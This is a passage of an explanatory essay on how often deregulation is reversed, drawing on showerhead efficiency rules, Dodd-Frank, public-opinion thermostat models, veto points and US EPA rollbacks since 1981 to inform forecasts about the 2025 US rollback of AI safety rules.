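# How Often Deregulation Is Reversed, and What That Suggests for AI Governance

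## What counts as a deregulatory turn, and what counts as a recovery?

Deregulation is the removal or weakening of government rules on an industry or technology. Governments have loosened rules on pollution, banking, nuclear power and the internet many times, and some but not all of those rules later came back. That history is evidence about whether, and how soon, the United States would restore any rules on artificial intelligence that it cut back in 2025.

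In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI safety. According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, the revoked order had included provisions for developers to share information about model safety with the government. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, sought to withhold some federal funds from states with laws the administration considers onerous, and called for a federal statute to override those laws.

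Whether the past offers any guidance for AI governance depends on what counts as deregulation and what counts as recovery. People use "rule" to mean a law, a regulation or a habit of inspection, and a rule can come back weaker, or come back and then disappear again.

### The five layers of a policy

A policy can exist at five layers: statute, agency rule, executive order, enforcement and staffing, and state law. American showerhead policy exists at all five because politicians have fought over it for more than a decade.

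A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and only the legislature can rewrite it. In 1992 Congress capped showerhead flow at 2.5 gallons (about 9.5 litres) a minute. The cap took effect in 1994 and is still the national standard, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project, a group that campaigns for efficiency standards.

An agency rule settles what the statute leaves unclear, in this case whether a fixture with three or eight nozzles is one showerhead or several. In 2013 the Department of Energy decided it was one, so all the nozzles together had to stay under the cap. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Myths and Facts* (2025), the first Trump administration redefined "showerhead" so that a fixture with several nozzles could exceed the cap, the Biden administration changed the definition back, and the department repealed it in April 2025. Congress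 did not amend the statute at any point.

The 2025 repeal began with an executive order, a president's written instruction to the executive branch. Trump signed the order, *Maintaining Acceptable Water Pressure in Showerheads* (2025), on April 9. Six days later the department published the repeal without the usual public comment, calling its decision "nondiscretionary" (Federal Register, 2025).

Enforcement and staffing determine whether a rule on the books has any effect. In May 2025, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the president told the department to pause enforcement of a group of water-use rules, covering showerheads, dishwashers and toilets, until it had rescinded or revised them. Manufacturers could then ignore the rules at little risk, even though nobody had repealed them yet. When an agency loses its inspectors, the effect is much the same, but often no document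 records the change.

State law is the remaining layer. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project counted 14 states that had adopted limits stricter than the federal one by 2024. California's is 1.8 gallons a minute. States could do this because the Department of Energy waived preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law on the same subject, in 2010.

So the repeal of April 2025 removed one part of the rules and left most of them in place. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Simplifies Water Conservation Standards* (2025) presented it as a return to the definition in the 1992 law, with the 2.5-gallon limit intact, and the repeal left the state limits in force. Federal action could still affect both limits, however. The May memorandum also called for a notice on how far federal law preempts state water rules, and for advice on which parts of the statute Congress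 should repeal or amend.

Supporters of the repeal had reason to want a change in the statute, since a later administration could restore whatever this one had repealed. On January 13, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 226 to 197 to put a looser definition into law (Bloomberg Government, *Bill Reversing Biden-Era Showerheads Definition Heads to Senate*, 2026). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce stated the aim in the title of its press release, *House Passes SHOWER Act to Protect Consumer Choice, End Regulatory Whiplash*.

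Agencies had also taken actions under the 2023 AI order, and revoking it did not automatically cancel them. A separate order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore directed agencies to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind the ones that conflicted with the new policy.

### Deregulatory turns

A deregulatory turn is a change that took effect and that removed or weakened an existing restriction on a technology or industry, or ended its enforcement. Promises and proposals do not count, and neither do bills that have passed only one chamber, as the showerhead bill had in January 2026. The European Commission's announcement in autumn 2025 that it intended to revise its AI Act does not count either, at least until a revision became law. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate,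 AI* discusses that episode. A refusal to adopt a new rule is also excluded, however close its supporters thought they were, because it does not change an existing restriction.

Policymakers can call for far more deregulation than they carry out. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, examined 19 European Union environmental laws that national governments or the Commission had publicly targeted for cuts between 1992 and 2014. They compared successive versions of each law, across 47 reforms, and coded the changes as expansion, no change or "dismantling", which means cutting, diminishing or removing a policy. Sixteen of the 19 laws underwent some dismantling. Even so, it was the least frequent direction of change, both overall and in the 29 reforms that followed public calls for cuts. The sample covers one policy field, and Gravey and Jordan do not present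 it as representative of EU law, but the results are a good reason to identify deregulation by changes in the law rather than by calls for cuts.

Gravey and Jordan's method also shows why it can be hard to say whether a reform "weakened" a law. They tracked the number of measures, the range of things covered and the strictness of the requirements, both for the law as a whole and for the individual instruments inside it. These could move in opposite directions within a single reform. When the EU rewrote its Bathing Water Directive in 2006, it dropped 26 instruments, including mandatory values for acidity and phenols, and added ten. Whether that reform counts as a deregulatory turn depends on how much weight each change is given, and they deliberately weighted every change equally.

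They left out enforcement because changes in it are hard to interpret without close knowledge of each country's practice. The definition above includes it, which captures more of what matters to a regulated company but relies on weaker evidence. Politicians often have a motive to hide cuts from the people affected, so any count that relies on the public record probably misses some cuts.

### Recovery, persistence and censored cases

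A loose recovery has occurred if a restriction serving much the same function as the old one returned at some point, even if it was weaker or the government later dropped it. A strict recovery has occurred if the restriction that returned was at least as strong as the old one and has stayed in force. Persistence means the deregulatory turn has stayed in place with no recovery.

Suppose a country limits its main airport to 20 night flights, and a new government abolishes the cap in 2001. In 2009, after years of complaints from residents, parliament sets a new cap of 30, which it abolishes in 2015. Under the loose definition, this is a recovery that took eight years. Under the strict definition, it is persistence, because the new cap was weaker than the original and did not last.

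| What happened after the cap was gone | Loose definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| No cap ever returned | Persistence | Persistence |
| Cap of 30 in 2009, abolished in 2015 | Recovery | Persistence |
| Cap of 30 in 2009, still in force | Recovery | Persistence |
| Cap of 20 in 2009, abolished in 2015 | Recovery | Persistence |
| Cap of 20 in 2009, still in force | Recovery | Recovery |

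The loose definition is enough for judging whether there will be another chance to regulate, but judging whether a protection will last requires the strict one. A case that meets the strict definition can also stop meeting it later. In 2023, the regulatory definition of a showerhead counted as a strict recovery because the Biden administration had fully restored it. By May 2025 it had been repealed again, so the case counted only as a loose recovery, and the second repeal counted as a new deregulatory turn whose outcome was still unknown.

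A turn too recent for its outcome to be known is a censored case. The term comes from medical statistics, where a study may end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Suppose that of ten turns, four ended in recovery, three have stood for decades and three date from last year. The recovery rate is 40 per cent if the three recent turns are counted as persisting and 57 per cent if they are left out. The second figure is usually fairer, but it can be too high, because a recent turn that a government reversed within months would count, while turns of the same age that still stand would not.

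Most of the AI turns of 2025 are censored in this sense. In June 2026 the federal government did introduce a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models (高, 2026, *从自由放任到提前审查，美国政府对AI监管态度缘何U型转变？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai), but it is too early to know what will become of it.

"Recovery" here means that a restriction returned, whether or not its return was good. The two American parties disagree about whether the showerhead rule deserved to return. Republicans regard it as unnecessary, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), while the Appliance Standards Awareness Project holds that it closed a loophole. Some restrictions are plainly worth losing. *The pendulum is the pits*, a Brookings essay from the end of the first Trump administration, argues that laws meant to safeguard public health obstructed the early response to COVID-19, and that some of the emergency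 deregulation might deserve to become permanent. If those laws came back in full, that would be a strict recovery and quite possibly a mistake. "Setback", likewise, describes the events of 2025 from the standpoint of people who wanted the rules.

### Base rates and reference classes

Metaculus' *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes a base rate as how common something is in a group, or how often an event has happened over some past period. The group is called the reference class. If 30 of 100 comparable restaurants closed within three years, 30 per cent is a sensible first guess at the chance that a new one will close within three years, before considering anything specific to that restaurant.

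The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the idea with a story, which the Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces. About fifty years earlier, he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook, and he asked each of them to write down when they would hand it in. All the guesses fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one member, a curriculum expert, how other groups at the same stage had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than about seven years. Minutes earlier he had made an optimistic guess himself, because he was thinking about this book and its good progress and had not considered it as one of a class of similar books.

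The expert's answer had two parts, the share of groups that never finished and a range of years for the rest. A useful forecast for AI rules needs both parts. When asked how the group compared with the others, the expert placed it slightly below average. An estimate starts from the base rate, and this kind of specific knowledge about the new case can then move it up or down.

Choosing the reference class is harder for AI than it was for the textbook. The revoked 2023 order belongs among executive orders that a new president cancelled, among safety policies for potentially dangerous technologies, and among American policies on digital industries. There is no reason to expect the same recovery rate in all three. *Multitudinous outside views*, a post on forecasting method, points out that counting similar events requires some prior idea of what makes events similar. Kahneman advised using more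 than one class. If the rates roughly agree, the estimate is probably about right, and if they diverge, the forecaster needs to think further. The rates may also diverge by chance, since only a few dozen turns are well documented.

### The limits of the pendulum comparison

Many people would expect AI rules to return because they see regulation as a pendulum, without counting how often it has swung back. Recent American history offers some support for this view. Brookings describes the Obama administration reversing George W. Bush's regulatory programme, the Trump administration reversing Obama's, and the Biden administration preparing to reverse Trump's.

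But it is not obvious that regulation has a fixed centre, as a pendulum does. According to the same essay, Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, both expanded regulation, and the deregulation of railways, trucking, airlines and finance began in earnest under Jimmy Carter and continued under Ronald Reagan. Policy moved in one direction for years at a time, even when the party in power changed. In the European sample, laws that politicians had singled out for cuts grew more often than they shrank, which looks more like a drifting centre than a swing around a fixed one. Much regulation also hardly changes. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, writing in The Regulatory Review, think rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, even when new evidence suggests a change. If they are right, the absence of a rule may also persist once companies and officials have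 got used to it.

Unlike a pendulum's swings, reversals come at irregular intervals. The showerhead definition dates from 2013; the government loosened it in 2020, restored it in 2021 and repealed it in 2025, so the gaps were roughly seven years, one year and a little over three. Elections set those dates, and the party in the White House does not change on a schedule. The pace may also be changing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Presidential Pendulums in Finance* argues that growing presidential involvement in financial regulation stands to speed up its cycles. When the intervals are irregular, the recovery hazard is a more useful measure. It is the chance that a government reverses a turn in a given year if none has done so yet. That chance can be high just after an election and close to zero for a decade afterwards.

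Finally, unlike a pendulum's swing, deregulation doesn't reverse on its own. The showerhead rule came back in 2021 because a new administration wanted it and the Department of Energy wrote and published a new definition.

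## Why does regulation come back in some cases and not in others?

A change of president was enough to bring back the showerhead rule. Other rules came back after a disaster or a lawsuit, and many never came back. A forecast needs to separate these causes, because the return of bank rules after a financial crash is weak evidence about a field that has had no crash.

### Crisis and the regulatory sine curve

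*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by the Columbia law professor John Coffee, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A few dozen banks can pay lobbyists to follow one rule for years, but millions of depositors won't, because no depositor would gain enough to justify the effort. Olson called such scattered groups "latent", and in ordinary times they usually lose.

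A disaster weakens the industry's advantage for a while. "Political entrepreneurs", meaning politicians or campaigners who take on the work of organising other people, rally the latent group while it is angry, and a law passes. Then the anger fades and the industry regains its advantage. Regulators carry out the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and eventually the legislature cuts the law back. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "regulatory sine curve".

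His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American response to the financial crisis of 2008. Section 956 required regulators to curb bonuses that encouraged reckless risks. Coffee (2018) traces what happened next in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. In 2011 regulators proposed rules, which they never adopted, that let each large bank decide which employees, apart from its top executives, could cause it serious losses. A 2016 version, tougher in some respects, was not adopted either, and the Trump administration shelved the project before any rule had taken effect to carry out the restriction Congress had passed.

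Other parts of the act took effect but were later cut back. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the closest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds. But Coffee accepts that hurried laws can go too far, so some of the erosion is correction. He thinks $50 billion was probably too low, and that an audit requirement arising from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cost smaller companies too much.

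If the theory is right, crises should produce many loose recoveries and fewer strict ones. The theory is less specific about how long the restored rules last. The American banking and securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank stood that way for a few years at most. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more vivid villains, and that the public finds the danger of one bank's failure spreading to others too abstract to stay angry about. These explanations are plausible, but he formed them after seeing the outcomes. His oldest case is also awkward for the theory, because he presents Britain's 1720 ban on forming joint-stock companies without a royal charter as a reaction to the South Sea Bubble, yet notes that the South Sea Company itself supported the ban to shut out competitors. Jihad Dagher's study of ten financial episodes tests the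 pattern more broadly.

The rules that follow a crisis also depend on which proposals already exist. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law*, which is critical of crisis legislation, argues that hurried legislators take ready-made proposals from the policy entrepreneurs they listen to and leave the rest to agencies. One of its two examples is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created to protect borrowers. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed it in 2007, before the crash.

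### Public opinion as a thermostat

Rules might also come back without a disaster, if voters notice that policy has moved too far and ask for a correction. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, put this as a simple model:

R = P* − P

P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it gets, and R is its demand for more. If people want a chemical plant to have 12 inspections a year and it gets 12, R is zero. If the government cuts inspections to four, R rises to eight, even though people still want 12. Once it restores the inspections, R returns to zero. Surveys can't measure P* this precisely, so researchers look at whether demand for more policy falls when policy rises, and rises when policy falls.

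Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured net support, the share of people saying the government spent too little minus the share saying it spent too much. When defence appropriations rose by 1 per cent, net support for more defence spending fell by 2.7 points, other things being equal. Across five areas of social policy, a 1 per cent rise in total appropriations lowered net support by only 0.18 points. In four of the five areas, net support did not respond reliably to that area's own budget. Wlezien attributes the difference between defence and social policy to the news, which covers the defence budget much more fully than individual social programmes. Most changes to regulations probably get even less coverage.

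But people may not need to follow the details. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) argues that voters infer what the government is doing from the president's party. If a Republican is in office, they assume that regulation is shrinking. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) calls this an "implied" thermostat. It should work only where the parties have taken opposite sides for years, so that voters can easily guess correctly.

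The evidence broadly fits. Opinion on regulating business moved away from the president's party by about 0.4 percentage points a year. The estimate for the environment was nearly as large but too uncertain to distinguish from no movement. On science and technology, where the parties have disagreed only occasionally, opinion if anything moved towards the president's party. Even for business, the shift adds up to less than two percentage points over a four-year term, which is unlikely to force a government to do much.

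The two explanations can both be true. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) found that Americans responded to total social spending and, separately, to which party held the White House. But that study concerns spending, and Coggins and colleagues measured who was president, not how strict the rules were. None of these studies shows that loosening a particular rule creates demand for its return.

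Answers to Gallup's annual question about business regulation do move in the expected direction. According to Gallup's *Big Business*, the share of Americans who said there was "too much" fell from 45 per cent in 2017 to 36 per cent in 2020, under Trump, and rose to 46 per cent in 2022, under Biden. In mid-2025 Gallup predicted another fall that September, but the figure stayed at 42 per cent and fell to 36 per cent only in September 2026. By then another 36 per cent said there was too little regulation, the highest share for that answer in a table that goes back to 1993.

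*Federalism Part 1* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth, 2026) pooled surveys from 1974 to 2025 and compared answers under presidents of each party. Among Republicans, 28 per cent said there was too little regulation when a Republican was president, compared with 16 per cent under a Democrat. Among Democrats that share hardly changed, and they were more likely to say there was too much regulation under a Republican. If opinion worked like a thermostat, with support for regulation rising when government deregulates, they would have been less likely to say so. Some of the movement seems to come from people who trust their own side to regulate, and a Republican who wants more rules from a Republican president does not necessarily want the previous president's rules back.

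### Elections and courts

A new party in power can restore rules whether or not public opinion has moved. The president appoints new agency heads, who review what their predecessors repealed and propose the old rules again. How long this takes depends on the rule's legal form. A president can replace an executive order on the first day, an agency rule usually takes months or years, and a statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and often more than that in the Senate.

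Whether regulation comes back also depends on whether the parties disagree about it. Coggins and colleagues point out that Democratic and Republican governments have made much the same decisions about space travel and national parks. Elections change little on such subjects. Where the parties disagree, the next president can use the same powers that restored the rules to remove them just as quickly.

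Courts can restore a rule even while the government that repealed it is still in office. An American agency that wants to repeal a regulation must generally publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that fit the evidence, just as it did when it made the rule. If it skips a step or gives poor reasons, people harmed by the repeal can sue. If they win, the judge can void the repeal, and the old rule then normally applies again. The environmental rollbacks of Trump's first term led to many such lawsuits. The agency may still try again with better reasons, so a court victory sometimes only delays the repeal.

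This route is available mainly against agencies, because the procedural law does not bind the president in the same way. Revoking an executive order therefore carries much less legal risk. The same route can also be used against new restrictions. Coffee recounts that in 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors. The court found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had not adequately weighed the rule's costs and benefits.

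### Veto points and fading attention

A veto point is a stage at which someone can stop a change, such as a committee, a second chamber or a president's signature. Veto points favour whatever is already in place. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have repealed the Volcker Rule, which bars banks from trading for their own profit, but the Senate did not pass the repeal. If both chambers had passed it, the Senate could then have blocked attempts to restore the rule. Deregulation by statute should therefore last longer than deregulation by executive order, which a later president can reverse alone.

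Coffee uses a similar argument to explain why Europe was slower than the United States both to tighten financial rules after 2008 and to loosen them. One party can control Congress, but no single party or election controls the European Union, so lobbyists need to win over more than one national leader. He admits that Europe's retreat might simply have been late.

Even where nobody blocks a rule's return, people may have stopped thinking about it. In a 1972 article called "Up and Down with Ecology", Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages, which *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists:

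1. The problem exists, but the public pays it little attention.
2. The public discovers it with alarm, and is enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise what significant progress would cost.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue enters a "post-problem" stage, in which other concerns have taken its place.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that government creation and reorganisation of agencies peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards. If restoring a rule works the same way, campaigners have little time to act, and a proposal that takes two years to draft may come too late.

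Gallup's polls show how briefly public demand for regulation can last. In early September 2001, 17 per cent of Americans said there was too little regulation of business. By June 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the collapse of the energy company Enron in an accounting scandal, the share had risen to 33 per cent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer. By September 2003 the share had fallen to 25 per cent. On a broader question, Gallup's *Record-High 62% Say U.S. Government Has Too Much Power* reports that in 33 years the public preferred a more active government only in 1992, 1993, 2001 and 2020, and soon moved back each time.

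The 2008 crisis is an exception. The share of people saying there was too much regulation of business rose from 38 per cent in September 2008, just before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, to 49 per cent in September 2010, two months after Dodd-Frank became law. Perhaps people wanted stricter rules for banks but not for business in general, or perhaps they were reacting to a Democratic president. Either way, Congress passed a major financial law without a surge in general demand for regulation.

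People can also support action on an issue while paying little attention to it. Resources for the Future, an environmental research institute, reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the biggest, while support for protecting the environment had lasted. Such support can help defend an existing rule, but it is less useful for restoring one, because somebody first has to put the subject back on the agenda.

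### Adaptation and lost expertise

The longer deregulation lasts, the more people adapt to it. Companies enter markets, merge or build products in ways the old rule would have forbidden, which gives them a reason to oppose its return. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that follow it.

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some sweeping reforms last and others erode, using cases that include airline deregulation, emissions trading, farm subsidies and taxes. He argues that lasting reforms destroy the existing "policy subsystem", the officials, legislators and organised interests that had run the policy, and change the political dynamic around it. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) draws the practical lesson that reforms are most durable when they change institutions or the way policy is made.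 A deregulatory law that closes the agency in charge should therefore be harder to reverse than one that requires the same agency to be more lenient.

Feedback can also protect restrictions and benefits. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to defend Medicare, the public health insurance he had created for them. According to Coggins and colleagues, Republicans stopped opposing Social Security, the federal pension programme, once it had become immensely popular. Both programmes gave people something they could see and would miss. But people often can't tell when a safety rule has protected them, which makes them harder to organise.

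Companies and workers may adapt to a rule they expect, even if it never takes effect. Coffee reports that many highly paid traders left banks for hedge funds, partly because they expected limits on bonuses, which regulators never adopted. He thinks their departure makes speculative trading at banks unlikely to return to its pre-2008 level.

Deregulation may also last if experienced inspectors and lawyers leave the agencies. A new administration may then have the authority to restore a rule but too few people who can write it, defend it in court or check that companies obey. The evidence is better for a decline in activity than for a loss of staff. The SEC brought 15 new enforcement actions against public companies in the first half of its 2018 financial year, 67 per cent fewer than in the same period a year earlier. The acting head of the consumer bureau dismissed its advisory committee,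 and Coffee describes the bureau as being in a "deep freeze". But he also says the SEC had more enforcement resources than any other federal agency, so a new chair could have changed course without rebuilding it. Staff who leave may also use their expertise on the industry's behalf, since Coffee expects former regulators to do much of its lobbying.

His remedy is a permanent watchdog outside the government, funded by a levy on the industry, with members who choose their own successors. It would comment publicly on proposed rules and perhaps delay weak ones. He wants it to counter the industry's influence by putting organised pressure on regulators after the public has lost interest.

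### Deregulation that worked

A simpler explanation for why some deregulation lasts is that the old rules were bad and hardly anyone misses them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that there is no movement to bring back the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled American air fares and routes, or the old limits on opening bank branches. It also says that even in the worst days of the financial crisis, few people took up calls to restore the repealed parts of the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities.

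That seriously challenges any account in which only lobbying and inertia keep rules from returning. If governments mostly leave successful deregulation alone and reverse the failures, the base rate of recovery reflects how often deregulation fails, and the chance that regulation returns in a new case depends on how well the deregulation turns out.

But a lack of protest is weak evidence that deregulation succeeded, because Olson's argument implies that a large, scattered group will stay quiet even when its members lose a good deal in total. The Glass-Steagall example is also less clear than it looks, because Congress did adopt the Volcker Rule, which limits some of the same risks by other means. Outcomes are a better test. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, a review of airline regulation and its reform, examines what happened to prices, routes, competition and quality of service after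 1978. Few fields have such detailed evidence, and without it, it may be impossible to tell whether a rule was never restored because nobody needed it or because nobody organised to bring it back.

### How to recognise each force

| Force | Signs that it is at work | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | A restriction returns soon after a disaster in the same field, and its sponsors cite the disaster | The restriction was already close to adoption before the disaster |
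| Public opinion | Demand for that specific rule rises after the loosening and before the recovery | Opinion changes only when the presidency does, or only after the rule has returned |
| Change of party | New leaders restore the rule soon after taking office, and votes split by party | The party that loosened the rule also restores it |
| Courts | A judgment voids the repeal and the old text applies again | The agency restores the rule without a legal defeat |
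| Veto points | Attempts at restoration win some votes and then stall at a particular stage | Nobody attempts to restore the rule |
| Fading attention | News coverage falls while support in polls holds up | Support falls as well |
| Adaptation | Companies that invested under the looser rules lobby against the old ones | Companies could return to the old rules at little cost |
| Lost expertise | Officials have the authority and the will, but miss deadlines or lose in court for lack of staff | The existing staff restore the rule quickly |
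| Success | The harms that critics predicted do not appear, and former opponents accept the change | The harms appear, but the people who suffer them are poorly organised |

Several of these signs can appear in one case. Dodd-Frank followed both a crash and the 2008 election, which gave the Democrats the presidency as well as Congress. Europe also tightened financial rules after 2008, although no single party had taken power there, so the crash probably mattered independently of the change of party. The American retreat is harder to attribute to a change of party. Coffee dates its start to 2012, under a Democratic president, and the bonus rules had stalled before Trump took office. This timing fits industry pressure and fading attention better.

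## What followed the rollbacks of US environmental rules?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has written and enforced most American pollution rules since 1970, and Congress has rarely repealed the laws behind them. Presidents who wanted looser rules have therefore worked mostly through the agency, in 1981–83, 2001–08, 2017–20 and from 2025. Other lists differ. For example, a 2017 essay in The Conversation by a former EPA staff member treats George H. W. Bush's budget cuts as a separate attempt to weaken the agency and does not mention his son's presidency.

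### 1981–83: cuts to staff and enforcement

Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election promising to relieve business of regulation. He chose Anne Gorsuch, an outspoken critic of the EPA, to run it, and she took office in May 1981. She left most of the pollution statutes in place but shrank the agency that applied them.

EPA administrator Anne Gorsuch believed the agency was grossly overstaffed, according to *EPA History (1970-1985)* (Wisman, 1985), which the agency published for its fifteenth anniversary. She submitted a budget that cut spending by 28 per cent, from $1,355 million to $975 million. The White House budget office wanted deeper cuts, and she appealed to the president to stop them. The EPA lost 4,365 employees, all but 236 of them through attrition. Enforcement suffered especially, with the number of civil cases referred to the Justice Department roughly halving between 1980 and 1982.

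A dispute over hazardous waste ended her tenure. In December 1980 Congress had created Superfund, a programme to clean up abandoned dumps and recover the cost from the companies responsible. The EPA finished its cleanup plan more than a year late, and its list of the 418 worst sites a year and a half late. Critics also accused it of accepting too little from companies in settlements. After a waste dump in California exploded in July 1981, for instance, the agency exempted one of the responsible companies from any future federal action over the site in return for a voluntary cleanup.

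House subcommittees demanded the enforcement files on 160 sites. The White House told Gorsuch to withhold them, and in December 1982 the House held her in contempt of Congress. She resigned on 9 March 1983.

The EPA began to recover while Reagan was still president. He brought back William Ruckelshaus, its first head, who took over in May 1983. The budget for the 1985 financial year restored part of the lost money and raised enforcement funding by more than 25 per cent. By 1984 the agency was referring more civil cases than it had in 1980.

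Congress then made it harder for future EPA administrators to delay rules as Gorsuch had. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 restricted the dumping of untreated hazardous waste on land and set deadlines for the EPA. If the agency missed certain deadlines, a ban took effect automatically. In 1986 Congress renewed Superfund with $8.5 billion over five years, compared with $1.6 billion in the original law, and required companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the public.

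A scandal at the agency and public alarm about toxic waste seem to explain the new statutes better than a change of party does. The Conversation gives much of the credit to Democratic majorities in Congress, whose investigations exposed what was happening at the agency. Democrats did control the House, but Republicans controlled the Senate until 1987, and Reagan signed both laws.

A plan to loosen the limits on lead in petrol also ended in stricter limits. In early 1982 the EPA considered relaxing or dropping them, at the urging of a White House task force. Doctors and campaigners objected, with unusually clear evidence. The average lead level in Americans' blood had fallen by more than a third in the late 1970s, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. In October 1982, with Gorsuch still in charge, the agency tightened the limits instead. In 1985 it cut the permitted amount by about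 90 per cent, to 0.1 grams a gallon, effective January 1986. Because the relaxation never took effect, this episode does not count as a deregulatory turn.

Some programmes were not restored. The EPA's noise programme, which had set limits for trucks, trains and compressors, wound down in 1981 and 1982 because the administration thought state and local governments should handle noise. Congress has not funded the programme since, although the Noise Control Act has not been repealed.

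A looser permit rule from 1981 survived too. Companies adding equipment in polluted areas had needed a permit for each significant new source of emissions. The EPA let states treat a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a furnace without the permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site. An appeals court rejected the change, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1984 in *Chevron v. NRDC*. Under the ruling, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. This principle, known as Chevron deference, helped administrations of both parties change policy without Congress until the Court ended it in 2024.

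### 2001–08: permits for old plants, and carbon dioxide

George W. Bush's EPA pursued its rollbacks through agency rules. The Clean Air Act exempts many older factories and power stations from modern pollution controls until they make a change that significantly raises their emissions. They then need a permit, which usually requires them to install the controls. The definition of an emissions increase therefore strongly affects which plants must install them.

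A rule that took effect in March 2003 let a factory compare its future emissions with its highest two-year average from the previous ten years. Suppose a factory's highest average was 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year, it has emitted 600 tonnes in each of the last two years, and it will emit 900 tonnes a year after a refit. It would need a permit if the comparison were with the last two years, because its emissions would rise by 300 tonnes. Under the 2003 rule it does not need one, because 900 tonnes is 100 below its highest average.

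The same rule exempted units that had installed good pollution controls within the past decade, and projects meant to reduce one pollutant even if they increased another. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down both exemptions in June 2005 but upheld the ten-year comparison, which is still available. A separate rule would have let companies replace parts worth up to 20 per cent of a unit's value without a permit. The court suspended it two days before it was due to take effect and struck it down in 2006.

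In 2003 the administration's EPA also rejected a petition to regulate carbon dioxide from cars, partly because it said it lacked the authority. The refusal was not deregulation, since there was no federal limit to remove, but it led to a lawsuit, *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in that case that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the Clean Air Act. It told the agency to decide, based on the science, whether they endanger public health or welfare.

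EPA staff drafted an endangerment finding in December 2007 and emailed it to the White House, where officials declined to open it. The court ruling led to no rules until the presidency changed parties. The EPA issued the finding in December 2009, under Barack Obama. The finding covered six gases. It did not itself limit emissions, but it required the EPA to set limits for new vehicles, which began with the 2012 model year. Industry groups challenged the finding and lost in 2012, as Earthjustice's *Defending EPA’s Endangerment Finding and Vehicle Emissions Standards* recounts.

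### 2017–20: repeals, and a partial restoration

The first Trump administration's agencies postponed rules that Obama's had issued late in his term, then repealed some and replaced others with weaker versions. When Joe Biden took office in 2021, his administration began reversing as much of this as it could.

Limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells changed repeatedly. Obama's EPA adopted them in 2016. Trump's EPA suspended parts of the rule in 2017, but the D.C. Circuit voided the suspension within weeks. The agency then went through the full rulemaking procedure and removed the methane limits in September 2020. In June 2021 Congress cancelled the removal under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both chambers void a recent agency rule, subject to the president's signature. The old limits came back after nine months. In 2024 Biden's EPA adopted stricter ones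 that also covered existing wells.

The Trump administration also weakened the greenhouse gas limits for cars in April 2020, and Biden's EPA adopted tougher ones in December 2021. By the 2026 model year, these were about as strict as Obama's had been, or slightly stricter.

Water protection recovered only in part. A 2020 rule removed federal protection from many wetlands and streams. A judge struck it down in August 2021, and Biden's EPA issued a broader definition in January 2023. Four months later, in *Sackett v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Water Act covers only wetlands with a continuous surface connection to larger waters. A president can no longer restore the old coverage without a new law.

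A 2020 rule on toxic air pollution also outlasted Biden's term. It lets a plant leave the strictest category of regulation if it cuts its emissions below certain thresholds. Earlier EPA policy had kept such plants in that category permanently. Biden's EPA narrowed the rule for some pollutants in 2024, and Congress cancelled that change in 2025. Environmental groups were still challenging the original rule that November, when the D.C. Circuit set a date for their opening brief, according to Inside EPA's *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case* (2025).

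### How the first-term rollbacks fared in court

By October 2018 the Trump administration had won one court challenge to its deregulatory actions and had lost or abandoned its position in 18, according to Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*. Most of these challenges concerned the EPA. The administration's win rate was 5 per cent, compared with an average of 69 per cent for agencies across eleven earlier studies.

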